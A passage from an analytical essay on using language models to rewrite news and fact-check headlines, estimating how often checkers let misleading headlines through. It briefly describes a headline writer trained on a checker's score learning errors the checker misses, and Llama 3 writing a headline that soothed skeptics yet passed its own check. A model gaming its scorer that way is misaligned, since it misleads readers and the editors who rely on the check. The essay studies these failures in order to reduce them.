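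But most rewritten headlines may mislead nobody. Suppose a newsroom rewrites 100 headlines, each seen by 100,000 people, and gains 200 readers from each, or 20,000 in all. If five of the headlines mislead 1% of their viewers, they mislead 5,000 people, a quarter of the number of readers gained. It would take 20 such headlines to cancel the gain, or a single headline that misled 20% of its viewers. A newsroom should therefore worry more about rare, badly misleading headlines than about the average quality of its rewrites.

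A new headline can also correct the beliefs of people who don't click. Suppose the Eastbrook newspaper replaces "Is Eastbrook's Water Poisoned?" with "Eastbrook's Water Is Clean: Inspectors Traced the Lead to Old Pipes in Three Homes". If this gives an accurate belief to 2% of the 100,000 people who see it, 2,000 people benefit, ten times the number of readers gained in the example. That would be worthwhile even if clicks stayed the same or fell a little. When only about one viewer in a hundred clicks, what the other 99 learn from the headline usually matters more than how many clicks it gets.

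This weakens the case for forward reference in corrections. People who don't click on a headline that withholds the answer learn nothing from it, so the headline needs a great many clicks to make up for that.

### The trial that would settle it

A fact-checking organization and a platform could run a trial together to test whether more attractive headlines spread accurate beliefs. For each correction, they would randomly assign people to see the original headline, a livelier one that gives the answer, a livelier one that withholds it, or no headline. An editor would approve all the headlines. The group that sees no headline would show what people believe without one.

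The researchers would record clicks and whether people reached the part of the article that gives the verdict. They would also survey a random sample of every group, including people who hadn't clicked, asking the next day and again a month later whether the rumor was true. To measure trust, they would show each person the same kind of headline for several months, then ask how much they trusted the fact-checker.

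Headline experiments often measure only clicks, perhaps because measuring beliefs would take far more people. About 42,700 viewers per headline type would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 1.0% to 1.2%. If 20% of people believed the rumor, detecting a one-percentage-point difference between two groups would take about 25,600 survey answers from each. If one person in 50 answered, the researchers would have to show each type of headline to almost 1.3 million people. They would also have to test many corrections so that a few unusual stories didn't decide the result.

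Supporters of rewriting would have their proof if, a month later, belief in the rumor was less common among everyone who saw a livelier headline than among everyone who saw the original, and trust had not fallen. If the headline that withholds the answer won the most clicks but left everyone who saw it no better informed on the whole, fact-checkers would have good reason to stop using such headlines.

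## Can automatic checks catch false and misleading headlines?

The biggest risk for a newsroom that rewrites headlines is the occasional one that badly misleads people. An automatic check could stop such headlines before anyone sees them. But developers usually report a checker's accuracy as a single figure, and an editor can't tell from it how many bad headlines will get through.

### From accuracy to published errors

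Suppose a checker passes 17% of unfaithful headlines and rejects 17% of faithful ones. HonestBait's faithfulness scorer was wrong about 17% of the time overall, but the equal error rates are an assumption, so the table is only an illustration. It shows what would happen to 1,000 headlines, depending on how many were unfaithful.

| Unfaithful before the check | Unfaithful headlines that pass | All headlines that pass | Unfaithful share of those that pass | Faithful headlines rejected |
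|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (6%) | 10 | 790 | 1.3% | 160 |
| 100 (10%) | 17 | 764 | 2.2% | 153 |
| 400 (40%) | 68 | 566 | 12.0% | 102 |

In general, if $b$ is the share of headlines that are unfaithful before the check, $m$ the share of those that the checker misses and $f$ the share of faithful headlines it wrongly rejects, then the unfaithful share of what passes is

$$\frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

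The 6% row is roughly what a good model might produce when asked for a plain summary. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and found about 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful. A model told to make its headlines attractive will probably do worse. In the 6% row, about three quarters of the headlines the checker rejects are fine, and an editor who keeps seeing this may start to ignore the checker.

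The miss rate can also be much higher in use than in testing. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a score describes a checker and a test set together, since tests differ in what they count as an error and in whether models or researchers produced the errors. For example, a test might contain unfaithful headlines of which two thirds belong to other articles and the rest have one small distortion. A checker that catches 98% of the mismatches and half of the distortions catches 82% overall. If the model being checked makes only small distortions, the checker will miss half of its errors. In the 10% row, that would raise the unfaithful share of headlines that pass from 2.2% to 6.3%.

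Training on general entailment examples carries a similar risk. Falke and colleagues found in 2019 that such training transferred poorly to checking summaries, according to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026).

Training the writer to score well on the checker can be worse still. Suppose a developer uses the checker's score as a reward, and the share of unfaithful headlines falls from 40% to 10%. In the extreme case, the 100 unfaithful headlines left in every 1,000 are all of a kind the checker can't recognize, so they all pass, along with 747 faithful ones. Then 11.8% of the headlines that pass are unfaithful, almost the same as the 12.0% before training, even though the checker's scores would have improved greatly.

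Having a model check its own headlines has a related weakness. In the study by Bago and colleagues, a strict fact-checker rejected 40% of the headlines that had passed both Llama 3's own check and a test with skeptics. If a checker passed 17% of bad headlines and rejected 17% of good ones, about three quarters of Llama 3's drafts would have to have been bad to produce that result. It seems more likely that Llama 3 overlooked the kinds of error it makes, or that the fact-checker applied a higher standard.

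### Google's headline detector

Most faithfulness checkers are designed for summaries or chatbot answers, but Google researchers built one for headlines. In *Why is this misleading?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 6,270 machine-written headlines and had three people with journalism degrees judge whether the article supported each one. By majority vote, 1,934 (31%) were judged unsupported. One of the paper's examples is "Cambridge university to stop online lectures", for an article about the university moving all its lectures online. Shen and colleagues say such failures are infrequent, so their collection probably contains a larger share of them than readers normally see.

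Their detector was trained first on public collections of entailment examples with written explanations, then on 5,190 of the labelled headlines. One classifier outputs a verdict and a reason, such as a conflict between two dates. A second classifier uses that reason as a hint to reassess the headline, and the detector averages the two classifiers' probabilities.

On 731 test headlines, the checker was right 84.5% of the time but caught only 67% of the unsupported ones. Its overall accuracy was higher because it rarely rejected a good headline (the published figures imply about 7% of the time). If 100 of 1,000 headlines were unsupported, it would let 33 of them through, and they would make up 3.8% of the headlines that passed. The imaginary checker in the table is slightly less accurate overall but lets through half as many unsupported headlines.

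The explanations did little to reduce the misses. A model of the same size, trained on the same headlines without explanations or entailment examples, caught 66.9% of the unsupported ones. A smaller model, BERT, classified 73.5% of headlines correctly but caught only 31% of the unsupported ones, so a checker can be right most of the time and still miss most unsupported headlines.

Misleading headlines can be hard even for people to catch. In one case, the detector rejected the headline "Lockdown at 16 hotspots in Thane till March 31" because it found no support for the date. Shen and colleagues count this as a mistake, since the article gives the date as "March end" and the human raters had approved the headline. But the article also reports that the Indian city had reversed its decision and limited the lockdown to particular floors or wings of buildings. The headline therefore seems misleading,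 though for a reason that neither the detector nor the raters identified.

### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

General language models and specialized checkers have both improved since then. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared them on 12 collections of documents and claims. They used macro-F1, the average of a checker's F1 scores for recognizing faithful claims and for recognizing unfaithful ones, so a checker can't score well by always giving the more common answer. Their own checker, FaithLens, is a fairly small model that also explains its verdicts.

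| Checker | Average of 12 collections | CNN summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 62.3 | 74.9 |
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 64.4 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | 86.8 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 72.7 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.0 |

The XSum column is the closest substitute for headlines, because XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Those summaries reword their articles heavily, so a checker can't rely on shared words and has to work out what the article entails, as *Thomson* (2026) explains in describing its own tests. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the average score rose by 10 points, but the XSum score fell by 2. Stronger models have come out since and may do better, but these results are a reason not to assume that general progress carries over to headlines.

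Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Si and colleagues estimate that checking about 1,200 cases cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and 10 cents with FaithLens.

Some apparent errors by checkers are errors in the human labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, 2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two collections of news summaries, where the models matched the labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two of the researchers then reviewed disputed cases and revised the labels. In the smaller collection, which had 235 summaries, this raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86% to 90% and Gemini's from 88% to 96%.

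Those gains are probably overstated. The reviewers could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, and they didn't review any case in which both models agreed with the original label. The reviewers also disagreed with each other on 12% of the disputed cases in the smaller collection and 17% in the larger one. The review did show that GPT-5 Mini misses some errors. In 11 cases from the smaller collection, it found no error where Gemini and the original label both indicated one, and the reviewers decided against GPT-5 Mini every time.

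Other cases have no single right answer. Ding and colleagues describe a summary stating that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times. The article mentions only his green jackets, so a reader has to know that Masters winners receive one. On average, about 9% of the models' sentences depended on outside knowledge like this. An editor might welcome "Six-Time Masters Champion" in a headline, but allowing facts from outside the article makes it harder for a checker to detect invented ones.

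### Asking a model whether a headline misleads

Even a perfect faithfulness checker would pass the true but misleading headline about lead in Eastbrook's tap water. Researchers can instead ask a language model whether a headline is misleading. Rony and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving models 60 headlines, each with its article's content. They report that GPT-4 was right 88% of the time, Google's Gemini 67% and GPT-3.5 48%.

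Their detailed counts are less favorable to GPT-4. They treated a headline as misleading if at least one of three annotators thought it was, which made 37 headlines misleading and 23 not.

| Annotators who found the headline misleading | Headlines | GPT-4 called misleading |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18 | 15 |
| Two | 9 | 3 |
| One | 10 | 2 |
| None | 23 | 1 |

By that rule, GPT-4 caught 20 of the 37 misleading headlines and classified 42 of all 60 headlines correctly (70%). It did well on headlines that everyone agreed about but badly on those that people disagreed about. GPT-3.5 caught 34 of the 37, but only because it called 55 of the 60 headlines misleading, which would make it useless to an editor.

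These models are long out of date, and a current one would probably do better on the clear cases. The disputed cases are harder to fix because the people labelling them disagree. In his 2025 dissertation, Rony had six journalists rate the explanations that GPT and Gemini models gave for their verdicts. The explanations matched human reasoning well when annotators had agreed, but often didn't convey the ambiguity when annotators had disagreed. A model that could warn an editor that some readers will misunderstand a headline would be more useful than one that gives a confident yes or no.

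### Asking a model whether the article is true

A headline that accurately summarizes a false article is still false, so a platform might also want a model to judge the article. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models the text of real articles, with no access to other sources, and asked whether each was real or fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 20.9% of the entertainment articles and 12.1% of the hard news articles fake. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and showed no comparable difference between the two kinds of news.

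To test whether the gossipy style was to blame, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles in the plainer style of hard news while keeping their main facts. GPT-5.2 then labeled 32% of them fake, up from 22%. It switched from fake to real on two articles and from real to fake on seven. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so the rise may be due to chance. DeepSeek labeled 10% fake both times, correcting three mistakes and making three new ones.

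Changes of that size could be ordinary variation between runs. When Lai gave DeepSeek the same prompt again for 249 real articles it had labelled fake, its verdict changed on 94. She had chosen those articles because DeepSeek got them wrong, so its verdicts on articles in general are probably more stable. Even so, a newsroom that checked each article only once would sometimes get a different answer from a second run.

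DeepSeek also recognized only about half of 347 fake entertainment articles as fake. A model can't reliably tell from an article's wording whether the events took place, so a useful check has to use other sources. This limitation matters less for corrections, because a fact-checker has already investigated the story.

### True stories that do harm

Checking headlines for truth and faithfulness would still leave much of the problem unsolved. In a 2024 *Science* paper, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand compared the harm from COVID-19 vaccine stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false with the harm from unflagged stories that encouraged skepticism. They ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning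 to estimate the effect of 13,206 links shared on Facebook, and combined each estimate with the link's number of views.

The researchers found that, in total, unflagged stories reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged ones. Flagged stories did more harm per view, but relatively few people saw them. On these estimates, removing every flagged story would have prevented only about 2% of the combined harm.

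The study estimated people's intentions to get vaccinated, not whether they did, and most of the estimates for individual links came from a model. An accurate report of a rare side effect can make people hesitate without misleading them, and no checker should block it for that reason. The headline suggesting that a vaccine had killed a doctor is more clearly misleading, but a checker that tested only for false statements could easily have passed it.

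### The sea-level headline

A headline can pass a check and still leave a misleading impression, as one that Llama 3 rewrote for climate skeptics shows. The model changed "Climate Science is Sound. Satellite Timelapse Doesn't Disprove Sea Level Rise" to "Experts Say Satellite Images Alone Can't Detect Sea Level Rise".

The images can't settle whether the sea is rising, and both headlines follow from that fact, so an entailment classifier should pass both. The original headline states that the images are no evidence against a rise, which corrects the rumor. The new one states that they are no evidence for a rise, which a believer in the rumor would be glad to hear.

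People who read only the original headline learn that a time-lapse is no reason to doubt sea level rise and that the science holds up, but those who read only the new one may conclude that experts looked for a rise and couldn't find one, or that satellites can't measure sea level. In fact, satellites have measured the rise for decades, using radar instead of photographs. People scrolling past could easily miss the word "alone", which suggests there is other evidence.

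Llama 3's instructions made this result likely, because the simplest way to avoid conflict with a false belief is not to contradict it, which defeats the purpose of a correction. The headline then passed Llama 3's own check.

Nobody has published a test of how readers interpret this headline, so skeptics may understand it better than this analysis suggests. A safer version would be "Why You Can't See Sea Level Rise in a Satellite Time-Lapse". Like the original, it avoids the word "climate" and gives readers a reason to click, but it treats the rise as real.

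### Slant in political headlines

Headlines can also mislead by accurately repeating a false claim. During a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) collected articles about the claim from outlets across the political spectrum and had five language models write headlines for the articles, using 12 versions of the instructions.

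The headlines said outright that the claim was false in 53.3% of cases, cast doubt on it less directly in 28.2%, and left it uncorrected in 18.5%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected least often (13.8%) and Llama 4 Maverick most often (24.8%). One uncorrected headline was "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets". A faithfulness checker would pass this headline because Trump did renew the claim.

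These percentages are approximate because Raman and colleagues sorted the headlines by keywords, a method that matched human labels 79% of the time. Their uncorrected group also includes a headline about a different town's mayor that doesn't mention pets.

The study measured political slant by placing each rewritten headline on a scale from typical left-leaning to typical right-leaning wording and comparing it with the published headline. The models made an existing slant significantly stronger in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. But a reversal isn't always an error. In one of the study's examples, "Springfield Haitians, other residents respond to being at center of immigration debate" became "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield". The new headline is harder on Trump, but people who scroll past it also learn that his claims lacked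 support. An editor has to compare it with the article, not the old headline, to judge whether it is a fair summary.

### Four places for a check

Developers can put a check at four points in the process, and each leaves different errors behind.

| Where the check acts | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Bad habits that a model would learn from unfaithful examples | Errors the model makes for other reasons |
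| Training reward | A general drift toward attractive but unfaithful headlines | Errors the scorer misses, which training may encourage |
| Steering each word | A risky word, while the model can still choose another | Problems that depend on the whole headline |
| Final gate | Any finished headline that the checker recognizes as bad | Any bad headline that the checker doesn't recognize |

Cleaning the training data, as Matsumaru and colleagues did, makes a model less likely to invent details but can't guarantee that any particular headline is accurate. A newsroom that uses a commercial model also can't do this. Training with a reward for faithfulness changes the model's behavior more directly, as Baidu's entailment scores showed, but a high score for attractiveness can still outweigh a low score for faithfulness.

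A system that steers the writing of a headline word by word has to evaluate the headline before it is complete. "Eastbrook's Water Is Poisoned" looks like something to avoid, but it could be the start of "Eastbrook's Water Is Poisoned, Claims False Rumor".

Only a final gate can refuse a headline outright, however attractive it is. That makes it the most valuable of the four for corrections, where one bad headline can revive a rumor. But the gate becomes much weaker if the system keeps trying until something passes, as the loop in the study of climate skeptics did. Suppose an article is so difficult that every draft is unfaithful, and the checker misses 17% of unfaithful headlines. One attempt gets a bad headline through 17% of the time, but five independent attempts do so 61% of the time, because

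$$1 - 0.83^5 \approx 0.61.$$

A newsroom should therefore limit the number of attempts and fall back on its original headline when they run out.

### An independent checker and a panel of readers

If an automatic check uses the same scorer that trained the model that writes the headlines, the bad headlines most likely to reach it are the ones it is least able to detect. A different checker that wasn't used in training should catch some of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines are unfaithful, and two checkers each misjudge 17% of the faithful headlines and 17% of the unfaithful ones. If their errors are unrelated, only about 3 unfaithful headlines would pass both checkers. Compared with using one checker, the unfaithful share of the headlines that pass would fall from 2.2% to about 0.5%. The pair would also reject 280 good headlines instead of 153, which is tolerable if the newsroom can publish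 its original headlines instead.

Real checkers tend to share some of their mistakes. In the smaller collection that Atasoy and colleagues used, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini both disagreed with the label on 21 of 235 summaries, whereas unrelated errors would have produced about four. The reviewers decided that the models were right in 15 of the 21, but in five of the other six, both models had passed a summary that the reviewers considered unfaithful. Checkers from different companies, trained on different examples, are therefore better than two copies of one model, but their errors won't be fully independent.

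A second faithfulness checker also doesn't catch wording that is true but misleading. The most direct test is to show people only the headline, ask them what happened, and compare their answers with the article. This test could follow Rony's experiment with 399 people, in which each participant read three headlines without the articles and answered one question about each, whose answer was in the article. People who saw misleading headlines averaged 0.8 to 0.9 correct answers out of three, compared with 1.8 to 2.0 for people who saw the repaired versions.

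The gap is partly due to the wording of the headlines, because Rony reworded three pairs that hadn't shown a clear enough difference in a trial run. His figures still show that a few simple questions can reveal a false impression people get from the headline alone, but they don't measure how misleading ordinary headlines are.

A newsroom could use the same method before publishing. For the sea-level headline, it would show some people the original and others the new version, then ask whether the sea is rising and whether satellites can measure it. With about 75 people seeing each version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 5% to 20%. It would usually miss a headline that misleads only one viewer in a hundred, but it would catch most of the badly misleading ones. Recruiting 150 people for every correction would be slow and expensive, so the newsroom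 could test only the headlines it expects to reach the most people and those for which its automatic checkers give conflicting results.
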